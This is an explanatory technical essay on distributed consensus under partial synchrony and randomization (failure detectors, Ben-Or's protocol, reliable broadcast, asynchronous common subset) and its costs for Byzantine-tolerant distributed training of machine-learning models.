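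"Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" describes the difference between an unknown bound and a late bound on message delay, Δ, as a game between the protocol's designer and an adversary. With an unknown bound, the designer presents a protocol and the adversary then chooses Δ. With a late bound, the adversary chooses Δ, the designer presents a protocol for it, and the adversary then chooses when the bound starts to hold. From then on, the bound only has to hold long enough for the nodes to decide.

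A protocol that works with any unknown bound on message delay also works if the bound takes effect only after some time, provided that earlier messages are delayed but not lost. If a bound Δ takes effect at time T, no message ever takes longer than T + Δ, so T + Δ serves as the unknown bound.

Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues (2024) first proved the converse in *Unifying Partial Synchrony* by slowing down the nodes' clocks. Their construction takes a protocol that requires messages to arrive within 1 unit of time from some moment on, and runs it on a network with an unknown delay bound Δ. Whenever the protocol reads the clock at time t, it gets √t instead. A message sent at time t and delayed by Δ then appears to take √(t + Δ) − √t, which shrinks as t grows. If Δ is 9, a message sent at time 16 arrives by time 25, so its apparent delay is at most 5 − 4 = 1. The apparent delay of every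 later message is also at most 1, so the protocol's requirement holds from then on.

Their proof covers any property that depends only on the order of events, such as agreement, validity and termination. It does not cover running time or statements about probabilities, and it assumes that all nodes read the same perfect clock.

A protocol that assumes message delays eventually become bounded must satisfy agreement and validity even if they never do, and only its termination may depend on timing. Dwork and colleagues point out that delays could become bounded right after a violation, in which case the run would satisfy the assumption and still contain the error.

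### A protocol that is always safe and decides once delays settle

Their protocol for crashes works in phases, and the nodes take turns as leader. It uses locks to keep a new leader from contradicting an earlier decision. A node that locks a value records the phase in which it did so, and as long as it holds the lock it will not accept any other value. Each phase has four rounds:

1. Every node sends the leader the values it would accept. These exclude values that conflict with its locks and values that it does not know to be allowed by validity.
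2. If at least n − f nodes, possibly including the leader, would accept some value v, the leader proposes v to everyone.
3. Each node that receives the proposal locks v and confirms this to the leader. The leader decides v if it has at least f + 1 confirmations.
4. All nodes tell each other about their locks. A node releases its lock if it learns of a lock on a different value from the same or a later phase.

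Safety follows from counting the locks. After a leader decides v, at least f + 1 nodes hold a lock on v. A later leader would need n − f nodes to accept a different value, but at most n − f − 1 are free to accept one. The locks also stay in place, because a node releases its lock on v only if it learns of a lock on another value from the same or a later phase. A leader proposes only one value per phase, so that other lock would have to come from a later phase, and no later leader can gather enough support to create it.

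For example, take three nodes with f = 1, where A and B start with 1 and C starts with 0. A leads the first phase, learns that B would also accept 1, and proposes 1. A and B lock it, B confirms, and A decides 1. The scheduler may now cut A off. The next leader needs two nodes that accept the same value, and only C could accept 0, so the leader can only propose 1 or propose nothing.

Suppose instead that A's proposal reaches neither B nor C. A has locked 1 but has only its own confirmation, so it cannot decide. Once B has learned that C started with 0, B and C may both accept 0 under a later leader, lock it and decide. When A learns of their later lock, it releases its lock on 1.

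Once delays have settled, the exchange in round 4 leaves at most one locked value among the working nodes. The next leader that does not crash receives messages from all of them, finds a value they all accept, and decides. All working nodes decide within 4(n + 1) rounds after GST.

The nodes also need to know how long a round lasts. In the simplest case, where all nodes run at the same speed, a round takes n steps to send a message to each node plus Δ steps to receive the replies. If Δ is unknown, round r lasts n + r steps. Early rounds may be too short, but every round from Δ on is long enough. Nodes ignore messages from earlier rounds, and a message that misses its round can only delay the decision.

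A Byzantine leader may propose a value that no node supports, so every leader must attach n − f signed statements from nodes that accept the value. The leader also needs 2f + 1 confirmations instead of f + 1, so that at least f + 1 honest nodes hold the lock. If nodes cannot sign messages, they can repeat each message to one another and accept it only after n − f nodes have repeated it.

The protocol for crashes requires n ≥ 2f + 1, and the Byzantine versions require n ≥ 3f + 1 with or without signatures. No protocol can tolerate more faults, because the partition argument still works under partial synchrony. The scheduler only has to delay the messages between two groups until both have decided. That takes a finite time, so it can happen whether the bound on message delay is unknown or holds only later. The thresholds are also unchanged if the limits on node speed are unknown or hold only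 later.

Lynch describes this protocol as a precursor of Paxos, which uses the same basic idea to agree on each successive operation of a replicated service and also handles crashes that erase a machine's working memory. Variants of Paxos are widely used. For Byzantine faults, the best-known protocol of this kind is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT). Wu and colleagues note that systems based on PBFT need timing assumptions only to guarantee progress. If servers use such a protocol to order gradient updates, network disruption can stop training but can't make honest servers apply updates in different orders.

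### Failure detectors

Chandra and Toueg separated the timing assumptions from the rest of the protocol. In their model the network is asynchronous, but each node has a failure detector, a module that lists the nodes suspected of having crashed. The module may list a working node by mistake and later remove it, and different nodes may have different lists.

Consensus is possible with surprisingly poor detectors. If a majority of the nodes never crash, two properties are enough:

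- Completeness: from some time on, at least one working node permanently suspects each crashed node.
- Accuracy: from some time on, no working node suspects one particular working node.

All the other working nodes may stay under suspicion forever. In a companion paper with Vassos Hadzilacos, Chandra and Toueg proved that no weaker information about crashes is sufficient, because any detector that makes consensus possible when a majority of nodes work can be converted into one with these two properties.

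Such detectors usually consist of time-outs. Each node regularly sends a message that it is alive. If A hears nothing from B for a certain time, it suspects B. If a message from B then arrives, A stops suspecting B and waits longer next time. When delays have a bound, known or not, A can make this mistake only finitely often before its time-out exceeds the bound. In a fully asynchronous network the mistakes may never stop, and no algorithm can guarantee that they stop, because such an algorithm would make consensus possible. Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* call failure detectors an abstraction of time in most systems. A designer can use them to prove a protocol correct without mentioning any particular time-out, but the system still needs timing assumptions.

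If the detector keeps making mistakes, the protocol may never decide, but it will not make contradictory decisions. Designers can therefore choose time-outs close to the average delay. The Isis system instead forced any suspected node to shut down, so that every suspicion became true. Each false alarm then shut down a working node, and Isis used time-outs of more than ten seconds.

Some tasks need better failure detectors than consensus does. In one version of the generals' problem, nodes can fail only by crashing, and every working node must output either the commander's message or a report that the commander has failed. Chandra and Toueg showed that a detector that never suspects a working node is sufficient for this task. The detectors they studied that can wrongly suspect working nodes are not sufficient, even if at most one node crashes.

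Byzantine faults fit this model badly. A crashed node stops sending messages to everyone, so a module can detect the crash without knowing the protocol. A Byzantine node can send its heartbeats on time while withholding a vote or sending different votes to different nodes. Whether a message is missing or wrong depends on the protocol's rules, and each of two contradictory votes may look correct to the node that receives it. A detector would therefore have to follow the protocol and compare what different nodes received. Wu and colleagues conclude that failure detection cannot be separated from the protocol as cleanly with Byzantine faults as in the original crash model.

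### A proposal to change the network link

Borrill (2026) argues in the essay *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* that designers should change the network instead of adding detectors or randomness to an asynchronous model. Borrill observes that a cable between two machines has a bounded delay, which follows from its length and transmission rate. Ordinary Ethernet does not use this bound, and the sender of a packet receives no confirmation from the link itself.

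In Open Atomic Ethernet, each end of a link has a register, and the two ends repeatedly make their registers agree. Each exchange finishes within a known time Δ and must leave the message in both registers or in neither. If nothing arrives within Δ, the receiver treats the other end as having sent nothing. Borrill calls this property "bisynchronous" because the outcome is available at both ends when the exchange is over.

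Borrill's design drops the theorem's premise of unbounded delay. Borrill states that the design does not violate the theorem, which applies only to asynchronous networks. The same is true of any network with a known delay bound, and protocols for such networks are older than the theorem. It is still unknown whether real machines connected in this way would satisfy the design's assumption about delay.

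The bound would have to cover the link, the programs that take part in the consensus protocol, and the time messages spend waiting at intermediate machines. Dolev and his co-authors proved that even with instant delivery, the possibility of one crash rules out consensus if nodes can pause for any length of time, can send to only one node at a time, and cannot receive and send in the same step. A network card may complete every exchange on time while the program using it is paused. The design prevents overflow by letting a machine send only when the receiver has space, so a slow receiver can make the sender wait.

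The both-or-neither guarantee also depends on a link that does not fail during an exchange. Suppose that any message might be lost and that two machines still had a procedure that always gave them the same outcome. The sender of the last message gets no confirmation that it arrived, so the outcome cannot depend on that message, and the machines could omit it. The same reasoning applies to each new last message until none is left. The machines would then have to agree without communicating. This is the two generals problem, and a known bound on delays does not solve it if messages can be lost.

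Borrill also argues that the register exchange is a stronger operation than reading and writing. In shared memory, an atomic swap between two memory locations makes consensus possible for any number of processes, even if some of them crash. But the theorem of Fischer and his co-authors is about messages, and a register exchange on a link needs both ends to take part. If one end has crashed, the other cannot complete the exchange alone, whereas a process can complete a swap alone as long as the shared memory keeps working. Borrill treats the register exchange and the atomic swap as equivalent without proving it, and calls consensus straightforward in this model without giving a protocol.

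The design could still make long delays rarer. Each machine connects to eight neighbours and switches to another link when one fails. Borrill expects the switch to take hundreds of nanoseconds. The essay acknowledges that a failure could still cut the network in two. A protocol that treats silence as proof of a crash could then let each half decide without the other, possibly differently. The protocols for partial synchrony avoid this by requiring a large enough quorum for every decision, so at least one half would have to wait.

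## Can random choices take the place of a bound on delays?

Protocols for partial synchrony may stop deciding for as long as delays have no bound, but randomized protocols can keep going because they do not rely on timing. Endless runs like the one Fischer and colleagues constructed are still possible, but their total probability can be zero, like that of a fair coin landing heads forever. The protocol then terminates with probability 1, which means the chance that some honest node is still undecided shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by.

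### Ben-Or's protocol

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gave the first protocol of this kind, only a year after the impossibility result began to circulate. The version for crashes needs n ≥ 2f + 1 nodes. Each node holds a bit, which is its input at the start, and every round has three steps:

1. Report: the node sends its bit to everyone and waits for n − f reports, including its own.
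2. Propose: if more than n/2 of these reports contain the same bit v, the node proposes v to everyone. Otherwise it sends a question mark. It then waits for n − f proposals.
3. Decide, adopt or flip: if at least f + 1 of the proposals are for v, the node decides v. If at least one is for v, it adopts v as its bit. If it has received only question marks, it flips a fair coin to choose its new bit.

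Bracha and Toueg's deterministic protocol can loop forever with three nodes and f = 1 when A and B start with 1 and C starts with 0. In the randomized protocol, each node waits for two reports and can propose a bit only if they match. The scheduler can prevent a match by letting A and B each hear from C, and C from A. All three nodes then send question marks and flip their coins.

The three coins match with probability 1/4. If they don't, two nodes hold one bit and the third holds the other, so the scheduler can do the same again. The probability that the coins fail to match in 10 consecutive rounds is about 6 percent, and for 50 rounds it is less than one in a million. Once all three coins show the same bit, every report and every proposal in the next round contains that bit, and all three nodes decide.

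If the scheduler instead delivers B's message to A in the first round, A proposes 1. Any node that receives this proposal adopts 1, and only a node that receives two question marks flips a coin.

### Why two nodes never decide differently

The coin flips affect only how long the protocol takes. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) derives agreement from two facts that hold whatever the outcome of the flips.

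No two nodes can propose different bits in the same round. A node proposes a bit only if more than half of the nodes reported it, so if two nodes proposed different bits, some node must have reported both 0 and 1, which a node that can only crash never does.

If a node decides v, every other node either decides v or adopts it in the same round. The deciding node received at least f + 1 proposals for v. Any other node waits for n − f proposals and misses at most f of them, so it receives at least one of those f + 1. All nodes that continue therefore start the next round with v and decide v in that round.

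Termination is harder to prove, because nodes flip their coins at different times and the scheduler can react to each result. Aguilera and Toueg allow a scheduler that knows every message, every node's state and every past coin flip, but not future flips. They show that any two consecutive rounds have a lucky set of coin results that leaves all nodes with the same bit. Which results are lucky depends on the scheduler's past actions, but not on its later ones. Two rounds contain at most 2n flips, so each pair is lucky with probability at least 1 in 2²ⁿ, and eventually a lucky pair occurs. Earlier published proofs assumed either fewer crashes or a scheduler that cannot see messages and states.

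### Private coins and shared coins

The protocol can be extremely slow. If n = 2f + 1, a node can propose a bit only if all f + 1 reports it collects are identical. If even one node has a different bit, the scheduler can prevent all proposals by making that node's report one of the f + 1 that every node collects. All n nodes then have to flip the same result, which takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds on average. That is 4 rounds with 3 nodes and about a million with 21.

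Ben-Or showed that the expected number of rounds is constant if f grows no faster than the square root of n. The number of heads in n coin flips typically differs from n/2 by about the square root of n, so one bit often has a lead too large for the scheduler to hide by delaying f reports.

Nodes can reach agreement quickly despite more faults by using a shared coin, which gives all of them the same random bit. If some nodes adopt a value v in a round and the rest flip private coins, they all agree only if every flip matches v. A shared coin replaces those flips with a single toss, which matches v half the time. The expected number of rounds is then constant, regardless of the number of nodes, provided that the scheduler cannot choose v after seeing the coin.

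Real shared coins are usually weaker than this. *Concurrent Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Expected-Constant Rounds, Revisited* (Cohen, Forghani and colleagues, 2023) defines one that gives all honest nodes the same random value with some constant probability. Otherwise, the adversary chooses each node's value, and the nodes cannot tell which case they are in. Using this weaker coin increases the number of rounds by only a constant factor.

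Ran Canetti and Tal Rabin built a common coin in 1993 that tolerates f < n/3 Byzantine nodes. Every node picks a secret random vote for each node and distributes it in pieces, so that a few nodes cannot reconstruct it early. Each node accepts f + 1 of the votes picked for it. At least one comes from an honest node, so their sum is random. The nodes reveal the votes only after they have fixed enough of these choices. A node outputs 0 if any of the sums it sees is 0, and 1 otherwise. All honest nodes output 0 with probability at least 1/4, and they all output 1 with probability at least 1/4.

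Another method uses threshold signatures, which are valid only if a minimum number of nodes contribute to them. The nodes sign the round number together and derive the coin from the signature, so a few Byzantine nodes cannot compute the coin in advance. The nodes must set up keys beforehand, and the method fails against an adversary that can break the cryptography.

A perfect shared coin can also make matters worse. Aguilera and Toueg used one in Ben-Or's protocol for crashes and proved that, if f is at least n/3, a scheduler that sees everything can prevent a decision forever with probability at least 1/2. With three nodes, two enter a round with opposite bits while the scheduler holds the third back in the previous round. The two exchange reports and send question marks, and one of them flips the coin and gets, say, 0. The scheduler now knows the coin's value, so it lets the third node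 enter the round with a 1. Two of the three nodes have then started with 1, so the third node can propose 1 and keep it as its bit. Two nodes again hold opposite bits, and the scheduler holds the remaining node back while they enter the next round.

Private coins defeat this strategy because one node's flip does not help predict the next one. The shared coin does work in this protocol if f < n/3, or if the scheduler cannot see messages and states. The software documentation *Honey Badger Byzantine Fault Tolerant (BFT) consensus algorithm* describes a message phase added to its agreement protocol to stop an attacker who controls the scheduler and one node.

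### From n > 5f to n ≥ 3f + 1

Ben-Or's version for Byzantine faults has the same steps but higher thresholds. A node proposes v after more than (n + f)/2 reports for v and decides v after more than (n + f)/2 proposals for v. It adopts v only after at least f + 1 proposals for v, because up to f of them could come from Byzantine nodes. The algorithm needs n > 5f, so tolerating one Byzantine node takes at least six nodes in total.

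With only four nodes, the algorithm can let two correct nodes decide different values. Suppose A receives proposals for 1 from itself, B and the Byzantine node D, and decides 1. C may receive A's proposal for 1 and question marks from itself and D. Because a single proposal could be a lie, C ignores it and flips a coin, and C may then decide 0 in a later round.

Ben-Or did not know whether n > 5f was the best possible. Gabriel Bracha soon reached n ≥ 3f + 1, the minimum for any protocol, by limiting what Byzantine nodes can do. Wu and colleagues explain that Bracha combined reliable broadcast, which stops a node from sending different messages to different nodes, with a validation step, which makes honest nodes reject any message that an honest node could not have sent. For example, a node that proposes 1 must have received enough reports of 1, and the others can check this against the reports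 they receive. A Byzantine node can then do little more than stay silent or choose among plausible messages.

Higher thresholds alone could not have achieved this. In *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience*, Attiya, Flam and Welch (2025) studied protocols like Ben-Or's, in which a node moves to the next round as soon as it has n − f messages, whatever they contain. They proved that if n is between 3f + 1 and 5f, no randomized consensus protocol of this form has a bounded expected number of rounds. If nodes also discard messages that miss their round, no such protocol works. The same limits apply to approximate agreement. To tolerate more Byzantine nodes, a protocol must let the contents of the messages determine how long a node waits, as reliable broadcast does.

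### Reliable broadcast

In a reliable broadcast, one node sends a value to all the others. If the sender is honest, every honest node eventually accepts its value. If the sender is Byzantine, either all honest nodes accept the same value or none accepts anything. The protocol that Bracha and Toueg describe for n ≥ 3f + 1 works in four steps:

1. The sender sends its value to everyone.
2. A node that receives the value v from the sender sends everyone an echo of v. It echoes only one value.
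3. A node sends everyone a ready message for v once it has more than (n + f)/2 echoes of v, or f + 1 ready messages for v.
4. A node accepts v once it has 2f + 1 ready messages for v.

Suppose one of four nodes, D, is the sender and is Byzantine. It sends 0 to A but 1 to B and C. Only A and D can echo 0, and a node needs three echoes, so no honest node will ever send a ready message for 0. D now sends an echo of 1 to B alone. B has three echoes of 1, from itself, C and D, so it sends a ready message for 1.

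If D does nothing more, B's ready message remains the only one and nobody accepts a value. If D sends a ready message to A, A has two, which is f + 1, so it sends its own. C now has ready messages from A and B, so it sends one too. All three honest nodes end up with three ready messages and accept 1. D can choose between these outcomes, but it cannot make only some of the honest nodes accept.

The thresholds guarantee this for any n ≥ 3f + 1. Any two sets of more than (n + f)/2 nodes share at least f + 1 nodes, at least one of which is honest. For honest nodes to be ready for different values, an honest node would therefore have had to echo both. A node that accepts v has ready messages from at least f + 1 honest nodes. These messages eventually reach everyone, so all the honest nodes, of which there are at least 2f + 1, send ready messages for v.

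The protocol is deterministic, but it does not contradict the impossibility theorem because it does not have to terminate if the sender is faulty. A node that has heard nothing can keep waiting and never has to work out whether the sender has crashed or is just slow. If a Byzantine sender splits the nodes between two values, they do not have to settle on one. Consensus, by contrast, requires a decision in both situations.

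The guarantee requires a lot of traffic when values are large. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) puts the number of messages at about n², each containing the full value. For 100 nodes and a one-gigabyte gradient, the echoes alone total roughly 10 terabytes. In protocols that split the value into coded fragments, traffic for the value itself grows with n instead of n².

### Agreeing on a set of inputs

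Consensus on one bit is enough to build agreement on many inputs. In asynchronous common subset, every node has an input, and all honest nodes must output the same set of at least n − f of these inputs. *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024) describes this as the strongest form of Byzantine agreement possible without synchrony. Li and colleagues' training system needs this kind of agreement because its nodes must all aggregate the same updates.

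The standard construction, from 1994, runs one binary consensus for each node, on the question of whether to include that node's input:

1. Every node sends its input to the others by reliable broadcast.
2. When a node accepts B's input, it votes 1 in the consensus about B, and likewise for the other nodes.
3. Once n − f of these instances have decided 1, the node votes 0 in all instances in which it has not yet voted.
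4. When all n instances have decided, the node outputs the inputs of all nodes for which the decision was 1. If one of these inputs has not arrived yet, it waits for it.

No honest node gets stuck. Honest nodes vote 0 only after n − f instances have decided 1, and the inputs of all honest nodes eventually arrive, so enough instances will decide 1. The wait in step 4 also ends. If the decision on B is 1, some honest node must have already accepted B's input, because validity would have forced a decision of 0 if all honest nodes had voted 0. Reliable broadcast guarantees that all the other honest nodes will accept the same input. The chosen set may still include up to f inputs from Byzantine nodes and leave out inputs from some honest nodes whose messages were slow.

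The nodes have to wait for the slowest of the n instances. If each instance ends with probability 1/2 in every round, one instance takes 2 rounds on average, but 64 in parallel take about 7. Cohen and colleagues note that the expected number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of instances, even if each instance alone takes constant expected time. Michael Ben-Or and Ran El-Yaniv had published a way to run many instances in constant expected time, and many later protocols relied on it. Cohen and colleagues found an error in its proof and gave a simpler protocol that does the same for f < n/3.

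### Random delivery

The nodes can remain deterministic if the randomness comes from the network. Bracha and Toueg call a scheduler fair if it meets two conditions. In every round, each node must have at least some fixed positive probability of receiving any other given node's message among the n − f messages it waits for. Whether one node receives that message in time must also be independent of whether another does. Under these conditions, there is some fixed positive probability in each round that all nodes receive messages from the same n − f honest nodes. When that happens, they all compute the same majority and adopt the same bit, as if they had flipped a shared coin.

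Bracha and Toueg calculated that their Byzantine protocol takes about 3.6 rounds on average to reach a decision, regardless of the number of nodes, if no node is faulty and every set of n − f messages is equally likely. But Byzantine nodes can delay a decision by keeping the numbers of zeros and ones balanced. If they make up a fixed share of all nodes, the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of nodes.

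*Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues, 2025) drops rounds from this assumption. At each step, the scheduler picks a sender and a receiver at random and delivers the oldest message waiting from that sender to that receiver. If it picked a random message instead, a Byzantine node could flood the network so that most of the messages delivered were its own. With n = 3f + 1, the paper's deterministic protocol always satisfies agreement and validity and terminates with probability 1. Guaranteeing termination in every run remains impossible, because the endless run from the original proof still exists.

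They were motivated by reports of asynchronous protocols that ran for long periods on ordinary wide-area networks without any coin and never got stuck. Nobody was attacking those networks, so the reports don't show how the protocols would fare against someone who controls the routers.

Random delivery also makes some things possible that coins do not. The partition argument rules out n ≤ 3f even with coins, but under random delivery the two groups are very unlikely to stay separated for long. Danezis and colleagues therefore give a protocol for n = 2f + 1 that always terminates and violates agreement or validity with a small probability that falls exponentially with the number of message rounds. Hu, Yang and Li (2026), in *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience*, use the same assumption to make reliable broadcast more efficient by having small random committees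 confirm each message instead of all n nodes. They prove that such committees cannot work with n = 3f + 1 if an adversary controls the order of messages.

The routes differ in what they let the adversary do and in what happens if it does more.

| Source of randomness | What the protocol assumes about the adversary | What can happen if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Private coins | It may see everything and order all messages, but it cannot predict future flips | The nodes may never decide |
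| Shared coin | It may order all messages, but it cannot learn the coin early enough to exploit it | The nodes may never decide |
| Random delivery, n = 3f + 1 | It controls the Byzantine nodes but not the order of messages | The nodes may never decide |
| Random delivery, n = 2f + 1 | It controls the Byzantine nodes but not the order of messages | Honest nodes may decide differently |

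## What happens to a training run that calls consensus at every step?

Suppose four servers hold copies of the same model and tolerate one Byzantine server, so n = 4 and f = 1. Workers send them gradients, and before every step the servers use consensus to choose the next update. When the network slows down, the run's behavior depends on whether the consensus protocol uses time-outs or random choices.

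### When delays grow

In a deterministic protocol for partial synchrony, a leader proposes the next update and at least three of the four servers must confirm it. If the message delay jumps from a tenth of a second to ten seconds while the time-outs are one second, the leader's proposal arrives too late, the other servers move on to the next leader, and the same thing happens again. No update gets three confirmations, so the model stays at the same step. Training resumes when delays shrink or the protocol has lengthened its time-outs enough.

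The copies do not diverge in the meantime. One server may have applied 1,000 updates and another only the first 998, because the last two decisions have not reached it yet. Both servers applied those 998 updates in the same order, so the slower one will hold the same model once it applies the other two.

In a randomized protocol, each server continues as soon as it has three messages, so in this example agreement takes about a hundred times longer but does not stop. But if the network splits into two pairs of servers, neither pair can collect three messages, and both kinds of protocol wait until the connection returns.

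The randomized approach needs more messages. In a common subset protocol, every server, not just a leader, proposes an update by reliable broadcast. One reliable broadcast among four servers takes 27 messages: 3 from the sender, 12 echoes and 12 ready messages. The four servers' broadcasts take 108 in total, not counting the votes on which updates to include. With 13 servers, the broadcasts alone take 4,212 messages.

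### The traffic per step

Most of these messages can be tiny, but the updates are large. The gradient of a model with one billion parameters takes up 2 GB at two bytes per number. The table gives estimates of the total traffic for one step with updates of this size. In the coded version, the sender splits its update into fragments and each node echoes only its own fragment. With four nodes, each fragment is half the size of the update, and any two fragments are enough to restore it.

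| How the nodes share updates of 2 GB | 4 nodes (f = 1) | 20 nodes (f = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| A leader sends one update to the others | 6 GB | 38 GB |
| Every node sends its update to all others, without consensus | 24 GB | 760 GB |
| Common subset with coded fragments | 60 GB | 2 TB |
| Common subset with the full update in every echo | 120 GB | 16 TB |

With four servers and coded fragments, each server sends about 15 GB per step, which takes 12 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training step in a data centre takes less than a second, and that a single exchange of uncompressed gradients over home connections takes tens of minutes, even without consensus.

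The nodes can avoid much of the extra traffic by running the protocol on fingerprints of the updates and then fetching the updates separately. A fingerprint is a short code, typically 32 bytes, computed from an update so that nobody can find a second update with the same code. With 20 nodes, the fingerprints in all the broadcasts add up to about half a megabyte. But a Byzantine node can get its fingerprint accepted and then withhold the update. Echoing the update itself, whole or in fragments, prevents this because the honest nodes together hold enough to restore it.

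### DFL-C: a common subset in every round

Li and colleagues published a training system called DFL-C in August 2026. In every round, the nodes run a common subset protocol on their updates, which they broadcast in coded fragments. Each node then computes a weight for every update in the common set and adds the weighted updates to the old model.

The protocol selects at least n − f updates, of which at most f are Byzantine. It requires n ≥ 3f + 1, so n − f is at least 2f + 1 and fewer than half of the selected updates are Byzantine, as many robust aggregation rules require. With ten nodes and f = 3, the worst case is three Byzantine updates out of seven.

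The weights depend on how close an update is to its nearest neighbours and on how steady the node's updates have been in recent rounds. A node's new weight is 80 percent of its old weight plus 20 percent of its latest score. A node gets no new score if the set doesn't include its update, so an honest node that is too slow five times in a row keeps about a third of its weight. If the others catch a node equivocating, its weight is zero for a fixed number of rounds. The proof sketch derives identical models from identical sets of updates, but this also requires identical weights, and the sketch does not show that all honest nodes detect the same equivocations.

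Li and colleagues compared DFL-C with BALANCE, a method in which each node combines its own model with any neighbours' models that pass a check, so the nodes' models may differ. Ten nodes trained a small image classifier, and the Byzantine nodes trained on false labels. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). In the skewed versions, each node's examples came mostly from a few classes.

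| Data | DFL-C accuracy | BALANCE, average | BALANCE, worst to best node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, evenly spread | 88.6% | 82% | 75–87% |
| Fashion-MNIST, strongly skewed | 68.3% | 55% | 35–69% |
| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 55.9% | 51% | 43–56% |
| CIFAR-10, strongly skewed | 45.7% | 36% | 19–48% |

The common model was about as accurate as the best BALANCE node and far more accurate than the worst. This difference could also come from connectivity, because each BALANCE node received models from only five neighbours, while DFL-C nodes drew on the whole network. Li and colleagues also tested the same common subset protocol with plain instead of weighted averaging. This version worked well against equivocation but did clearly worse than DFL-C when nodes trained on false labels.

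Consensus took tens of milliseconds for the small classifier and between seconds and tens of seconds for ResNet models, which have tens of millions of parameters at most. Li and colleagues call this minimal compared with training time, which is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a round of training took one to four hours. On their GPU machines, a training session took only 3 to 10 seconds, so consensus on a ResNet model could take longer than training. Li and colleagues leave networks of more than 13 nodes to future work.

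### Several servers that never agree on a model

Del Pozzo and colleagues' scheme, which appeared in January 2026, does not use consensus. It tolerates f Byzantine servers, which they call aggregators, out of n if n is greater than 3f.

Consensus would have helped protect privacy. Clients mask their updates, and the aggregators may uncover only sums over many clients. If they uncover two sums that differ by one client, anyone can subtract one from the other to get that client's update. The aggregators could prevent this by agreeing on one set of clients, but that is the common subset problem, which the paper avoids, citing the theorem of Fischer and his co-authors.

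A public function of the round number assigns each client to exactly one aggregator. Each aggregator can compute the assignment alone, so they don't have to agree on it. A Byzantine aggregator might still request two sums over slightly different subsets of its own clients. To remove the masks from a sum, it needs help from n − f aggregators, and each honest one helps it only once per round. Any two groups of n − f aggregators share at least one honest member, so the Byzantine aggregator cannot unmask both sums.

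Each aggregator then averages the sums from the first n − f aggregators it hears from. These may differ from one aggregator to another, so the aggregators may finish a round with different models. Deterministic protocols cannot avoid this in an asynchronous system with faults, but the common subset in DFL-C does, using random choices and more traffic. Del Pozzo and colleagues call the differences unavoidable in such a system, and their scheme only requires each final model to be within a chosen distance of the best one. Because clients cannot check a model by comparing copies, n − f aggregators jointly sign each model to certify that its aggregator computed it correctly.

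Their experiments also point to a problem for any system that proceeds without its slowest nodes. In a simulation with 1,500 clients, the fast clients held only images of the digits 0 to 4 and the slow ones only 5 to 9. An aggregator that used the first updates to arrive reached about 50 percent accuracy. One that waited for more updates and favoured the clients it had included least often reached 98 percent. A common subset protocol doesn't solve this by itself, because it can leave out the same slow nodes every round.

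That simulation used only one aggregator, so it does not show how much the differences between models matter. In runs that tolerated one or two Byzantine aggregators, accuracy fell because clients had to add more noise for privacy. The scheme also assumes that clients may crash but never send false updates.

### What blockchain-coordinated runs agree on

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many machines copy and keep in the same order by consensus. Some open training runs, in which volunteers contribute computers over the internet, use a blockchain for coordination but don't send the gradients through it.

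*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter language model in this way, with at least 70 participants over the course of the run. In each round, every participant trains for 30 steps, compresses the change in its parameters and uploads it to its own cloud storage. A validator, a machine that scores the uploads, selects up to 20 of them. All participants download the selected updates and apply the same average, so they all have the same model.

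The run used the Bittensor blockchain and a reward mechanism called Gauntlet. According to *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), Gauntlet stores on the chain the keys for reading each participant's storage and the scores that determine its pay. Participants also use the chain as a clock, and the validator ignores uploads that miss the deadline. Several validators may score the participants, and a consensus protocol combines their scores to determine payments. But in the 2025 implementation, the list of updates to apply came from a single validator, the one with the most money at stake. The participants had identical models because they all followed that validator's list, without running consensus on it. The paper says that later versions could decentralize this role.

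Gauntlet also offers an answer to Blanchard and colleagues' objection to agreeing on updates, which was that nodes cannot check whether an update comes from real data. The validator assigns data to each participant, then measures how much the participant's update reduces the loss on that data and on other data. The reduction should be larger on the assigned data if the participant trained on it. The check covers only a few participants per round, and the paper concedes that a harmful update can get through before its sender's score falls. The system therefore scales all updates to a similar size to prevent any one from dominating the average.

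With Covenant-72B's compression settings, each update is about 2 GB, the size assumed in the traffic table. If 20 participants ran a common subset protocol with coded fragments, each would have to upload about 100 GB per round. At 110 megabits per second, the upload limit that the Covenant-72B paper assumes, this would take two hours, compared with 20 minutes of training per round. The paper reports only 70 seconds of communication per round, which seems too low because a single 2 GB upload would take more than two minutes at that speed.

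Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a similar division of labour in Psyche, a network for training language models, starting with a 40-billion-parameter model. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants, starts and ends each phase, and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which data. The participants send their compressed updates directly to one another. Some also act as witnesses and report to the chain which results have arrived. If too few witnesses report, the run pauses. Consensus on the chain therefore controls when training continues, but the models still differ slightly between nodes because the nodes never average their full, uncompressed data.

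Other runs do not use consensus even for membership. Avraham and colleagues trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 volunteer nodes, which joined and left throughout. A single program run by the organizers controlled who could take part. Each node held one section of the model, and nodes with the same section occasionally averaged a small fraction of their parameters in the background. The paper describes the copies of a section as "in consensus", meaning only that their parameters stay close. The training loss still closely tracked that of a conventional run. In smaller tests, results became worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of the nodes took part in the averaging.

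### Is a common order worth its price?

Keeping the models identical prevents them from drifting apart and makes them easier to audit. Nodes can compare fingerprints of their models, because changing a single number changes the fingerprint. In Psyche, where honest models differ slightly, a checker must decide how much difference to accept. The limit must be loose enough to accept honest work but strict enough to stop an attacker from steering the training with small changes. Nous Research calls practical verification an open problem.

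To end up with identical models, the nodes must agree on the updates and also aggregate them in exactly the same way. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Even two chips of the same type may produce different results.

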